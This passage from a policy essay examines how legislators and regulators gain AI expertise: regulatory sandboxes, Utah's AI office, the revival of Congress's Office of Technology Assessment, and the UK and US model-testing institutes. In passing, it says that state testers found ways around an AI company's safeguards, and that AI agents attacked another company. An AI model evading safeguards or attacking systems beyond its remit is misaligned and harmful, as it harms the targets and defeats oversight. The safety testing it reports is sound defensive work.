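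Founders are good witnesses on that last point. If a small company can't work out whether its product counts as high-risk, the rule may have a drafting problem that a large company's lawyers would hide by finding a way around it. Requests for finance are different because they depend on spending priorities. The article also warns that broad measures against dominant platforms could burden small firms. That may be true, but the platforms would also want startups to make this argument.

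Tech.eu, which is sympathetic to the founders, cites friendlier language from British policymakers but no rule that changed because of the visit. It expects any progress to be incremental. American aides have also travelled to Europe to see AI companies, for example on the Innovative Future Collective's London trip, but the results are no better documented.

### Attendance instead of learning

None of these programmes has published a test of what participants knew before and after. Stanford HAI's *Empowering Policymakers* (2025) reports that 35 California policymakers attended a one-day camp in December 2024, and that more than 10,000 people registered over three years for a course Stanford HAI helps run for government employees. Registration doesn't show that people watched the lectures or understood them. Mykel Kochenderfer, who teaches at the congressional camp, says the faculty also learn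 about the government's priorities, which is plausible but also untested.

There is no documented case of a tour, boot camp or founders' visit changing a clause in an AI law. Wald told the Washington Examiner's *Dozens of congressional staffers descend on Stanford for AI boot camp* that applications rose by 40% in 2023, which shows that aides value the programme, though perhaps for the trip rather than the training. If Stanford has more suitable applicants than places, it could measure what the boot camp teaches by choosing among them by lottery, then giving those admitted and those turned away the same short test a few months later. The questions could come from real bills, such as whether a company could comply with a given clause and how an inspector would check.

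## Regulatory sandboxes in finance and AI

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator watches a product in use, usually with real customers, for a limited time and with safeguards agreed beforehand. This shows the regulator more than legislative staff see on a company tour, where they spend an hour or so with a product. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks and other financial firms, opened the first sandbox in 2016. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) traces the idea to Mark Walport, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, who based it on clinical trials of medicines. By 2023 there were about 100 sandboxes worldwide, and the AI Act now requires every EU country to run or share one.

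Like a clinical trial, a regulatory sandbox limits how many people a bad product can harm. But drug trials usually decide at random who gets the drug, while a sandbox admits the firms the regulator prefers, which makes it much harder to tell afterwards what the sandbox achieved.

### How the FCA's sandbox works

Take a start-up whose software recommends investments without a human adviser. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, it would go through five steps:

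1. The start-up applies, describing its product and how it wants to test it. The product has to be within the FCA's remit, genuinely new, good for consumers and ready to test, and the firm has to need the FCA's support.
2. The FCA screens the application in two to three weeks. A panel of senior staff then takes 8 to 12 weeks to decide, and the firm can't appeal.
3. A case officer spends about four weeks with the firm preparing the test and its safeguards. A firm without a licence also applies for a restricted one, which allows only the activities in the test plan.
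4. The firm tests the product for about six months, on a small scale and under supervision.
5. Within three months of finishing, the firm sends the FCA a report on the results. It can then ask the FCA to lift the restrictions on its licence.

From application to the end of the test, this takes nine or ten months, plus however long the licence takes.

The safeguards depend on the product. In one early test of automated advice, customers received the software's recommendations immediately, but the firm told them not to act until a second message confirmed that a qualified adviser had checked the advice. This let the FCA see what the software would recommend by itself without customers losing money on bad advice. Every firm also needs a plan for stopping the test early. One firm used its plan because too few customers signed up, according to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*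 (2017).

Few applicants get in. In the first two rounds, 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 of those ran tests. (The FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026) gives the number accepted as 55.) In the year to March 2026, 142 firms applied and the FCA accepted 14. The most common reasons for refusal were that the firm didn't need the FCA's support or that its product wasn't really new, according to the FCA's *Theme 4*.

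### Guidance and relief

Sandboxes combine guidance on what the rules require of a firm with relief from a rule or from punishment for breaking it. People often confuse these two kinds of help. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page lists tools of both kinds, and one that falls between them.

| Tool | Kind | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Signposting | Guidance | Points the firm to existing rules and advice |
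| Informal steer | Guidance | Gives an early view of how the rules may apply, which the FCA can later change |
| Individual guidance | Guidance | Explains how the FCA interprets a rule for this particular test |
| Restricted authorisation | Between the two | Licenses only the test, with requirements in proportion to it |
| Waiver or modification | Relief | Lifts or changes an FCA rule for the test, but not national or international law |
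| No-enforcement letter | Relief | Promises no disciplinary action over the test, though customers can still make claims |

Guidance helps when a firm misunderstands the rules or is unsure how they apply. moneyGPS, an Australian financial guidance software company, didn't know whether it would need permission to operate in Britain. After the FCA gave it an informal steer, it changed its plans and decided to enter the market through a partner. Relief from a rule is for a firm that understands the rule but is hindered by it. Whether the firm should get relief depends on what the rule protects, and a small test can provide some evidence about that.

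The FCA gives much more guidance than relief from its rules. In the sandbox's first year, the FCA used restricted authorisation more than any other tool, and it still says the sandbox is "not regulatory exempt". moneyGPS got its answer from a separate service, Innovation Pathways, which gives guidance without a live test. By the end of 2023, that service had accepted 735 firms, compared with 172 for the sandbox, according to the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*.

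### Do participants raise more money?

The best-known evidence for sandboxes is about fundraising. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) started with the 118 firms that the FCA accepted between 2016 and 2019. It excluded large companies such as HSBC and firms with incomplete records, which left 56, most of them young.

The FCA admitted firms in five groups, so the economists could compare firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter later. To use invented numbers, if the first group's funding rose by 20% after entry while funding for firms still waiting rose by 5%, the estimated effect of the sandbox would be 15 percentage points. The economists also matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 firms that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location, business status and the sex of the chief executive.

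Both comparisons gave almost the same result. After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more, or roughly $700,000 for an average deal. Their chance of raising money in any quarter rose by about 3 percentage points, from an average of 6.1%. This is an increase of about 50%, the figure promoters prefer to use, as in The Global City's *When regulation enables innovation*. Even so, a firm in the sandbox would still raise nothing in about nine quarters out of ten. The effect on the amount raised peaked in the third quarter after entry and disappeared after about two years. A later version of the study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also found that participants were more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

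The 15% estimate depends on the unit of money used, because firms raised nothing in most quarters. Zero has no logarithm, so the economists added one to each amount before taking logarithms. When a firm goes from raising nothing to raising $1 million, the logarithm rises by 0.69 if the amounts are in millions of dollars, and by 13.8 if they are in dollars. Cornelli and colleagues report that other statistical methods led to similar conclusions, but the change in the chance of raising money is easier to interpret than the percentage.

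A harder problem is that the FCA selects firms with new products that are ready to test, and investors look for those too. Comparing early entrants with later ones helps, because the FCA eventually accepted them all. Cornelli and colleagues also found that firms had not been raising more money than the others just before they entered. But a start-up may apply when it has finished its product and is about to approach investors. Its funding would then jump soon after entry even if the sandbox did nothing, and earlier fundraising wouldn't reveal this.

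*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found that firms in the same sandbox were larger and raised money more often than similar start-ups, but that neither their size nor their fundraising changed by a statistically significant amount after they entered. The study matched each participant with a fast-growing start-up founded in the same industry and year. Participants averaged 22 employees, compared with 11 at the other firms, and raised money in 17% of quarters, compared with 13%.

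The two studies' estimates are compatible. Hellmann and colleagues estimated that entering the sandbox lowered a firm's chance of raising money in a quarter by 1.4 percentage points, but their sample was small, and their reported figures imply a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The 3-point rise that Cornelli and colleagues found is well within that range. The sandbox probably helps firms raise money for a while, but some of the difference between its firms and others exists because it admits better firms.

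Hellmann and colleagues also found that after a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry, and more of them raised money. They think competitors benefit from seeing what the FCA will accept. If they are right, the sandbox also helps firms that never took part. This finding is less certain, because the effect appeared only in some quarters, and the FCA may have chosen firms from industries that were about to grow anyway.

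### What do regulators learn?

Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University who has criticised sandboxes for years, argues in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) that even if the sandbox did raise funding by 15%, this would show that the firms benefited, but not that regulation improved. Funding doesn't show whether a product is good for its customers, and a regulator that helps a harmful company find investors has made things worse. Cornelli and colleagues accept the general point, and write that their results don't necessarily mean that sandboxes make society better off.

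Allen also doubts that sandboxes are a good way for regulators to learn. Firms volunteer for them, so a regulator sees neither the companies that designed their products to comply from the start nor those that claim the law doesn't apply to them, which were the main problem for New York City's hiring law. A regulator that has picked a firm has a stake in the firm's success and may become a "cheerleader" for it. The regulator may also adopt the firm's view of the technology, especially if it has no engineers who can question what the firm says.

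Her most practical argument is that regulators can learn without relaxing any rules. She cites a 2019 report by a United Nations adviser's office and a Cambridge research centre, which found that most questions raised in sandbox tests could be settled without a live test. Talking to firms is cheaper, and a regulator can talk to many more of them.

Defenders of sandboxes answer that a regulator learns things from a product in use that it would not learn from a meeting. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* describes their argument that regulators can see where risks actually arise and adjust the requirements to fit. This is plausible for AI, because a system can behave differently with real users than in its maker's tests. In the FCA's automated-advice tests, human advisers checked the software's recommendations to real customers, and firms could correct the algorithm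 where it went wrong.

The FCA's 2017 report also says that requirements meant for full-sized insurers prevented some start-ups from underwriting insurance, even in small tests. They had to work through an established insurer instead. The FCA said that such insights would feed into its policymaking, but the report doesn't name a rule that it changed as a result. Nearly a decade later, the FCA's *Innovation Insights* is similarly vague about a test by Bourn AI, which uses AI to assess loans to small businesses. It says that the test gave the FCA insights into the responsible use of AI in lending, but not what the insights were.

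Allen goes slightly too far in saying that nothing is known about sandboxes' effect on regulation, because she cites a study of it. In that study, Douglas Sarro, another law professor, found that Canadian regulators kept using their sandbox tools on cryptocurrency trading platforms long after the firms had officially left the sandbox. The regulators also tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from ordinary securities, or after it had hurt enough customers to attract attention. These findings support her. Her argument that generative AI had little to offer, based partly on a model's miscounting the letters in "strawberry", has held up less well. Her doubts about sandboxes don't depend on it.

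### Utah's mental-health law

Utah comes closest to showing that an AI sandbox office changed a law. Its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which opened in July 2024. The office can study a subject, advise on it, and sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which relaxes state rules for one company on certain conditions. A 2025 summary for the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board lists only four staff.

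The office started with chatbots that offer mental-health support, because they do work that a person needs a licence to do. Utah News Dispatch's *As AI in mental health evolves, one states wants to regulate it* (November 2024) reported that the state wanted to look for bad practices before they became normal. According to the University of Utah's SCI Institute, the office's review involved clinicians, people who had lived with mental illness, technologists, academics and regulators. A legislator introduced H.B. 452 in February 2025, and the bill became law on 25 March.

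The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Work* page says that its research helped inform the law, and mentions three results:

- protection for what users tell a chatbot, including a ban on selling or sharing their data without permission
- limits on using those conversations to target advertising
- a safe harbour for companies that develop chatbots responsibly

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)* explains that the safe harbour is an affirmative defence, meaning a company accused of breaking the law can defend itself by proving that it had written and followed detailed policies. The law also requires chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI.

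These rules are fairly good compared with other AI laws. A company knows whether it sells user data, and an inspector can open the app and look for the disclosure. None of the duties requires engineers to measure something they can't. The law also applies to only one kind of product, so it doesn't need a definition of AI broad enough to cover everything from spreadsheets to agents.

It is less clear how much of this Utah owes to the office. "Helped inform" is the office's own phrase, and its director, Zachary Boyd, co-wrote the commentary that the SCI Institute summarises. The law created new rules instead of amending old ones, so comparing it with earlier law doesn't show what legislators would have written without the review. Still, the office chose the subject, consulted people about it and saw a law on it within nine months, which no company tour or boot camp has matched.

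The office also credits the result to research and consultation, not a live test under relaxed rules, which fits Allen's claim that regulatory relief isn't needed for learning. The facts didn't determine the policy, either. In the same year, Nevada passed a law that bans AI systems from providing mental healthcare, with fines of up to $15,000. Legislators in both states could have read the same research and still disagreed about whether a chatbot is better than a long wait for a therapist.

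### Prescriptions without a doctor

Utah has since used its power to relax rules for a riskier use of AI. On 6 January 2026, it announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls this the first state-approved programme of its kind. The AI can't start a patient on a new drug, but according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, it can renew 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, for up to 90 days at a time.

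Accounts of the safeguards differ on how much doctors review. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that doctors review the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients as they happen, and for the next 1,000 afterwards. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says that a doctor has to approve the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which reviewers sample about 10%. The second version is much stricter, because with 191 drugs, the first would give doctors hardly more than one patient per drug before the AI worked alone.

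On 20 April 2026, more than three months into the pilot, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state with concerns about the agreement. The Utah Department of Commerce responded the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

A second pilot began on 5 October, as Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. According to Becker's, it lets an AI from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, though only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, and the oversight loosens in three stages:

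| Patients | What a doctor does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the AI's decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a sample each week |

Loosening in stages is sensible, but a few hundred patients are too few to rule out rare dangerous mistakes. If the doctor finds none in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be about 3%, because an AI with that rate would get through 100 patients without a dangerous mistake about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). After 500 patients without one, the same calculation gives a rate of about 0.6%. At that rate, the AI would make about 60 dangerous mistakes in treating 10,000 people.

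That may be acceptable for mild acne creams, since the worst mistakes are probably rarer and less serious than with heart medicines, but it would be a poor basis for letting the AI prescribe stronger drugs. Reviewing a prescription also shows only whether a doctor agrees with it, not whether the patient's skin improved or an allergic reaction followed. To learn that, Utah would need to follow up with the patients and preferably compare them with people who saw a doctor.

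Utah's office says it uses its findings in published guidance and in the terms of later agreements. It is too early to say whether the pilots will lead to a rule change for everyone else.

### Norway and Spain

In Norway and Spain, lessons from the sandboxes have gone into guidance instead of new laws. Norway's data protection authority runs a sandbox for AI products that use personal data. It can't exempt participants from the EU's data protection law, which applies in Norway, because a national authority has no power to suspend it. The authority helps participants work out how the law applies to their systems. It also publishes a report on each project, so a hospital or bank that never took part can read the advice.

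Spain's sandbox is the first to test systems against the AI Act. It opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. That December, AESIA, the Spanish agency for AI supervision, used the experience to publish guidelines on complying with the Act. Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament, *AI regulatory sandboxes*, considers Spain the most advanced EU country in developing AI sandboxes.

The Norwegian authority has an easier job than Spain's because its law has been in force for years, and courts and regulators have interpreted much of it. Spain is explaining duties that no company has to meet until December 2027, and most of the harmonised standards for them don't exist yet. Spain's guidelines don't bind other countries and may have to change when the standards are published.

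But Spain's work is more urgent for the same reason. The Act doesn't specify whether 690 wrong labels among 100,000 loan records are few enough. In a sandbox, the authority could examine a bank's records, ask what it would cost to check them again, and tell the bank whether to continue. After a few such cases, it could write guidance for other banks. Such guidance makes a vague duty easier to follow, but no sandbox could have helped the bank comply if the final AI Act had kept the impossible demand for data "free of errors".

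### What the AI Act offers companies

The Act's main incentives for companies to join a sandbox include advice from the authority, which is free for small firms, and protection from fines. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith doesn't have to pay administrative fines for breaking the Act during the test. It remains liable for any damage it causes others. Critics say this liability may put companies off, but removing it would be worse. Someone wrongly rejected by a hiring tool would then lose the right to compensation simply because the tool was being tested in a sandbox.

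The third reason is the exit report, which the authority writes, whereas in the FCA's sandbox the firm does. It records what the company did, the results and what both sides learned. The company can use it as evidence in its conformity assessment, and Article 57 requires the bodies that do these assessments to take it "positively into account". That is weaker than the legal presumption a company gets from following a harmonised standard. Ahern thinks many companies may prefer to wait for the standards, both for this reason and because a sandbox can't relax the Act's rules for them.

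The protection from fines does little before the high-risk duties apply, because until then there are no fines for breaking them. The advice is more useful during that period, but hardly any companies can get it. According to Ahern's August 2025 count, which Marcelin reports, Spain had a working sandbox, five countries were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 had announced nothing. (These add up to 26, so one of the 27 countries is missing.) In May 2026, three months before the original deadline, Spain's was still the only one operating, according to The Regulatory Review.

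The Digital Omnibus then moved the deadline for opening a sandbox from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, only four months before the duties start for stand-alone systems such as credit scores. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and works as fast as the FCA, its first participants will finish testing around June 2028, half a year after they had to comply. The sandbox can still help with later products, but it will open too late for the first wave of companies to learn what the law means, or for legislators to learn which duties don't work, before the duties begin.

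### Cost, uneven practice and favouritism

The delay is because sandboxes take a lot of staff. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for the 2019 report that Allen cites had badly underestimated the work. The work is harder for AI because one authority may have to advise on a hiring tool, a medical device and an exam-marking system in the same year. The FCA keeps its workload down by rejecting 90% of applicants. That is harder to do under the AI Act, which requires authorities to give broad access and "keep up with the demand for participation".

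Small countries can share a sandbox with their neighbours, and the Commission has proposed one at EU level for the systems it supervises itself. Regulators can also give companies a written answer when that is all they need, and save live tests for questions that only a test can settle. The FCA's experience with its guidance service suggests that written answers would be enough in most cases.

Sharing would also reduce the risk, raised by Ahern, that companies will look for the most lenient sandbox. They have an incentive to do so because they can sell a system that complies in one EU country in all the others. No national authority may relax the Act, so decisions should differ little on a clear duty, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine. They could vary more on a phrase like "the best extent possible", whose meaning depends almost entirely on the authority's reading.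 One country might accept the bank's 690 errors while another made it pay for a second round of checking.

The Act has some protection against uneven advice. National authorities have to report their sandboxes' results each year to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. In December 2025 the Commission also published draft common rules on things such as who can join and what a test plan contains. The draft doesn't set a limit on errors, so advice will probably remain uneven until there is a standard on data.

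Favouritism is the objection with the most evidence, which comes from the study that promoters often quote. Cornelli and colleagues think that investors treat a place in the sandbox partly as a sign of quality. If so, the FCA's choice moves money towards the firms it picks, and a rejected competitor with an equally good product may lose out. The best reply is that Hellmann and colleagues found growth among other start-ups in the same industries, though they didn't show that the rejected firms shared in it.

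Sceptics of the EU's scheme also fear that large companies will take most of the places, because they have lawyers to handle the applications. But in 2025, 87% of the firms that applied to the FCA's sandbox or its guidance service were start-ups with fewer than ten employees. The AI Act also gives small European firms priority for places in the EU's scheme.

Regulators would help firms outside the sandbox more if they published the advice they give inside it. The FCA promises applicants confidentiality, and under the AI Act an exit report becomes public only if the company and the authority both agree. Companies have a fair claim to keep their code and business plans secret, but a much weaker one to keep secret how a regulator interprets the law. Norway's reports show that an authority can publish its interpretation without revealing a company's code or plans.

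## Technical offices inside government

Fellowships and company tours are temporary, but a government can hire technologists permanently. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and closed it in 1995. In October 2026, five House members introduced a bill to bring it back. The British and US governments also employ researchers to test AI models.

### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

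In the 1960s, Congress got much of its technical advice from the executive branch, often from the scientists who would spend the money it was voting on. Representative Charles Mosher of Ohio complained in 1972 that agency experts left Congress "constantly outmanned and outgunned". The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) gave legislators their own experts. According to the Congressional Research Service's history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, six senators and six representatives sat on OTA's board, split evenly between the parties. The chair alternated between the two chambers.

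A committee chair, OTA's board, or OTA's director, after consulting the board, could request a study. Staff then assembled a panel of experts and interested groups with conflicting views, and hired contractors for knowledge they lacked. Outside experts reviewed the work before publication. The final report laid out options without recommending one, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) explains, which left legislators to choose between values.

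From 1985, Congress capped the Office of Technology Assessment's staff at 143. Its budget reached $21.3 million in 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 prices. It published about 750 documents in all, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

### Lie detectors

Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, mentions the accuracy of polygraphs, or lie detectors, as one of OTA's subjects. OTA's polygraph study is also one of the clearer cases of a study that influenced a law. In 1983, the Reagan administration wanted to use polygraphs more widely to catch officials who leaked secrets, and a House committee asked OTA whether they worked. OTA reviewed the research and found some evidence that polygraphs could help investigate a particular crime, but very little that they worked for screening large numbers of people.

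Screening is harder because few of the people tested are guilty. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 job applicants are thieves, and a test is right 90% of the time for both thieves and honest people. It would flag 9 thieves and 99 honest people, so about 92% of the people flagged would be innocent. An employer who heard only that the test was "90% accurate" would probably expect most of them to be thieves.

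In 1988, Congress banned most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants. OTA deserves only part of the credit, because unions had campaigned against the tests for years and many states had already restricted them. The law exempted the government, so the agencies whose plans had prompted the study could go on using polygraphs. Still, it met most of the criteria for a good rule. For example, employers and applicants both know when a lie detector is used.

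### Slow, partisan or redundant?

Critics most often complained that OTA was slow. A full report could take 18 months or more, and a Congress lasts only two years. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House science committee, said in 2001 that reports often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. OTA also gave briefings, testimony and short memos, which were faster. Representative Rush Holt defended the reports as so relevant that many were still useful in 2006, but even those may have arrived too late for the votes they were meant to inform.

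The Office of Technology Assessment faced charges of partisanship early on. By 1977 its first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. Some board members had their own aides working there. The second director, Russell Peterson, wanted more independence and drew up his own list of priorities, according to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment*. After John Gibbons took over in 1979, he deliberately stayed out of partisan fights, and the board stopped choosing staff and advisory panels.

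The best-known dispute came in 1984, over a paper on President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and OTA refused. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said the paper contained errors and secret information, and accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan. Specialists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory also questioned the paper's accuracy. Gibbons had three analysts review it. They advised him to stand by it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence.

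A finding that a president's favourite weapon won't work is bound to please his opponents, so the anger it caused doesn't alone show bias. Choosing reviewers both sides trusted would have been a better response to that anger. Heritage's verdict was mixed, since the same publication said that OTA performed an important function and that its quality controls seemed as careful as those of similar offices.

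The rules on who could request a study made the suspicion worse. Democrats controlled the House from OTA's founding until 1995, so House Republicans chaired no committees and had to request studies through a Democratic chair or the board. Even if OTA's reports were fair, they could still mostly address one party's questions.

In 1995, the new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), arguing mainly that it was redundant. Representative Ron Packard, who led the subcommittee on Congress's own budget, said other offices did the same work, although he also said OTA had "good, solid professionals". Senate Republicans argued that the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers legislators' questions on every subject, could take over many of OTA's duties, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. Members of the Senate's spending committee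 replied that the two offices worked so differently that a merger would harm CRS.

Two House Republicans, Amo Houghton and Henry Hyde, supported a failed compromise that would have moved most of OTA's analysts to CRS and cut the budget from $22 million to $15 million. Their effort, and Packard's praise for OTA's staff, make it hard to accept Moran's account of the closure as an act in support of "ignorance". The majority had promised to shrink Congress, and OTA was easy to cut because few members would miss it. The Federation of American Scientists thinks this lack of demand was the real cause. It is probably right, but demand was low partly because most members were not entitled to order a study.

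### Fewer committee staff

The same majority also cut the staff of House committees, who do much of the work of writing bills and running investigations. Lenhart (2026), in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, says that committee staff now number just over half their peak in the early 1990s. The data behind this cover only the House and end in 2023:

| Year | House committee staff |
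|---|---|
| 1992 (the peak) | 2,233 |
| 1994 | 1,947 |
| 1995 | 1,258 |
| 2023 | 1,170 |

Most of the fall happened in a single year, when the number dropped by 35%, and it has never recovered. Lenhart, who worked in Congress as a technologist from 2020 to 2023, blames the shortage for narrow bills and for hearings staged to get attention online, and says lobbyists often influence or even write the bills' text. A committee with half the staff has less time to check what a lobbyist tells it, though the figures don't prove her account.

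Congress has since used the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, to rebuild some of what it lost. GAO began with a trial study in 2002 on using biometrics, such as fingerprints, at the border, and had published 16 technology assessments by April 2020. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team with 49 analysts and plans for as many as 140, about the size of OTA. The team also audits federal science programmes, writes guides on estimating the cost of big projects, and gives committees technical help.

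The argument that OTA would duplicate other offices is therefore stronger now than in 1995. Supporters of a new office reply that GAO mainly evaluates existing programmes and that CRS has to cover every subject quickly, an argument made in the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*. This describes the two agencies fairly overall, but it understates what GAO's technology team was set up to do.

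### The campaign to bring it back

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, several writers called for Congress to revive OTA. Moran made the case in September 2026, noting that six large technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. Tudor's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (2026) followed in October. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) quotes Representative Sam Liccardo of California as saying that Congress must "dramatically increase" its base knowledge to legislate meaningfully. The federation is hardly neutral, since it keeps OTA's archive and has offered Congress its own AI policy proposals.

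On 29 October, Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced H.R. 10946 with three other Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte. The bill would revive OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Takano says in Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) that the office could give members unbiased feedback on legislation. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists and engineers from universities and companies for up to a year.

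Similar bills failed in earlier Congresses, including one that Sen. Ben Ray Luján announced in *Luján, Tillis, Takano Introduce Legislation to Modernize Technology Access and Knowledge*. That bill also had a Republican sponsor in the Senate. The new bill was pending at the start of November. If it doesn't pass before the next Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), Takano's previous House version of the bill, was meant to fix OTA's old faults. Any member could have requested a study, and the office would have had to accept roughly equal numbers of requests from each party. Staff could have helped members word bills without waiting for the board's approval. This last change would be the most useful for AI rules, because an engineer who read the superintelligence bill before its release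 could have told its sponsors within an hour that it would ban some ordinary software.

Funding is a bigger obstacle than design. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so it could reopen the office by funding it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out. H.R. 10946 specifies no funding, and Will gives $6 million as the most recent request. In its last full year, OTA cost about $234,000 per authorised employee in 2019 prices, including contractors. At that rate, $6 million would have paid for about 26 people in 2019 and would pay for fewer now. If each of the 535 voting members of Congress asked one question a year, each employee would have to answer about 20, besides producing any long studies.

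A smaller rival proposal is the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), a draft published in July. It would give Congress a science and technology adviser with a small office. The adviser would come from either CRS or GAO, and the deputy from the other. The office would assess technologies on request, help committees recruit their own experts, lend them staff, and keep a database of congressional fellows. The National Academy of Public Administration, which studied Congress's needs in 2019, similarly recommended adding an adviser and strengthening CRS and GAO. It didn't evaluate reviving OTA, because it thought Congress had already given OTA's job to GAO.

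The adviser would probably do more to make up for the loss of committee staff, since an assessment is of little use if nobody on the committee has time to read it. But the draft would let either chamber remove the adviser by a simple resolution, so an adviser who told a new majority that its main AI bill wouldn't work could be dismissed within weeks.

### Testing models in Britain

Unlike OTA, which mostly evaluated research that others had done, the UK's AI Security Institute does its own. The British government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its researchers test whether they can get models to help with tasks such as cyberattacks or making biological weapons, and look for ways around the safeguards meant to prevent this. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it advertised research jobs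 at up to £145,000 a year. That is high for the civil service, though the leading AI companies pay much more.

The British institute gets access to models, sometimes before their release, through voluntary agreements with the companies. In September 2025, Anthropic described how testers from the institute and its American counterpart had found ways around its safeguards, one of which led the company to redesign part of its system instead of fixing a single vulnerability. It is much harder to identify a government decision that followed from the institute's findings. Ministers receive its advice, but when that advice stays private, outsiders can't compare it with what the ministers did next.

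The institute's expertise hasn't led quickly to legislation either. In July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on companies developing the most powerful models, but it hadn't introduced a bill by the end of 2025. California passed SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, without a team comparable to the institute, one of the strongest government teams for testing AI.

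In Washington, too, better technical advice can improve the text of a bill, but it doesn't secure the votes to pass it. Lenhart cites the 2022 data privacy bill as an example of serious work by committee staff, but Congress never passed it. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and that AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump.

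### The American counterpart

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, also tests models under voluntary agreements. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it and increased its focus on competitiveness and national security. Because the executive branch both created and refocused the center, a later administration could change its role again or close it.

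Obernolte has tried to make the center's position more secure. On 25 June 2026, the House science committee advanced his bill to put the center into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would offer some protection, but OTA also had a statute, and Congress closed the office by ending its funding.

### What permanent staff can and can't provide

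A permanent office can build institutional memory that a series of fellows can't. Someone who has watched two bills fail over the same undefined word can warn the drafters of a third. Offices that hire their former fellows get some of this benefit. Public funding also avoids the conflict of interest that critics saw in the AAAS fellowships.

The American proposals would give up some of these advantages. Experts on leave for a year would be as temporary as fellows, and an engineer who will soon return to an AI company may hesitate to criticise it. Takano's 2023 bill left the board to set policies on such conflicts of interest. The Tech CONNECT draft would allow unpaid staff and require monthly briefings with contributions from technology industry leaders, but it does not specify who else should speak. Either office could deal with much of the problem by publishing where its temporary staff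 came from and keeping them away from questions that affect their employers.

Sponsors want temporary staff partly because permanent ones are hard to hire. Rep. Sara Jacobs (2025), introducing a bill to improve federal recruitment, said that companies can hire faster and pay more, which leaves important government jobs unfilled. Higher salaries like Britain's help, but no legislature is likely to match what an AI company pays its best researchers. An office that helps draft bills needs somebody who can tell whether a company could comply with a clause. Many good engineers can do that, so the office may not need top researchers.

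Testing the newest models requires rare skills and access to them, which companies can refuse as long as it is voluntary. Testers who depend on the companies' goodwill have a reason to be careful about publishing embarrassing results. A revived Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) would have more power to obtain information, because the 1972 Act lets its board subpoena documents and witnesses. But the Act also forbids the office from operating laboratories or test facilities, which might prevent it from testing models itself. Executive agencies must give OTA technical assistance on request, so it could ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for help, though CAISI's agreements with the companies might limit what it could share.

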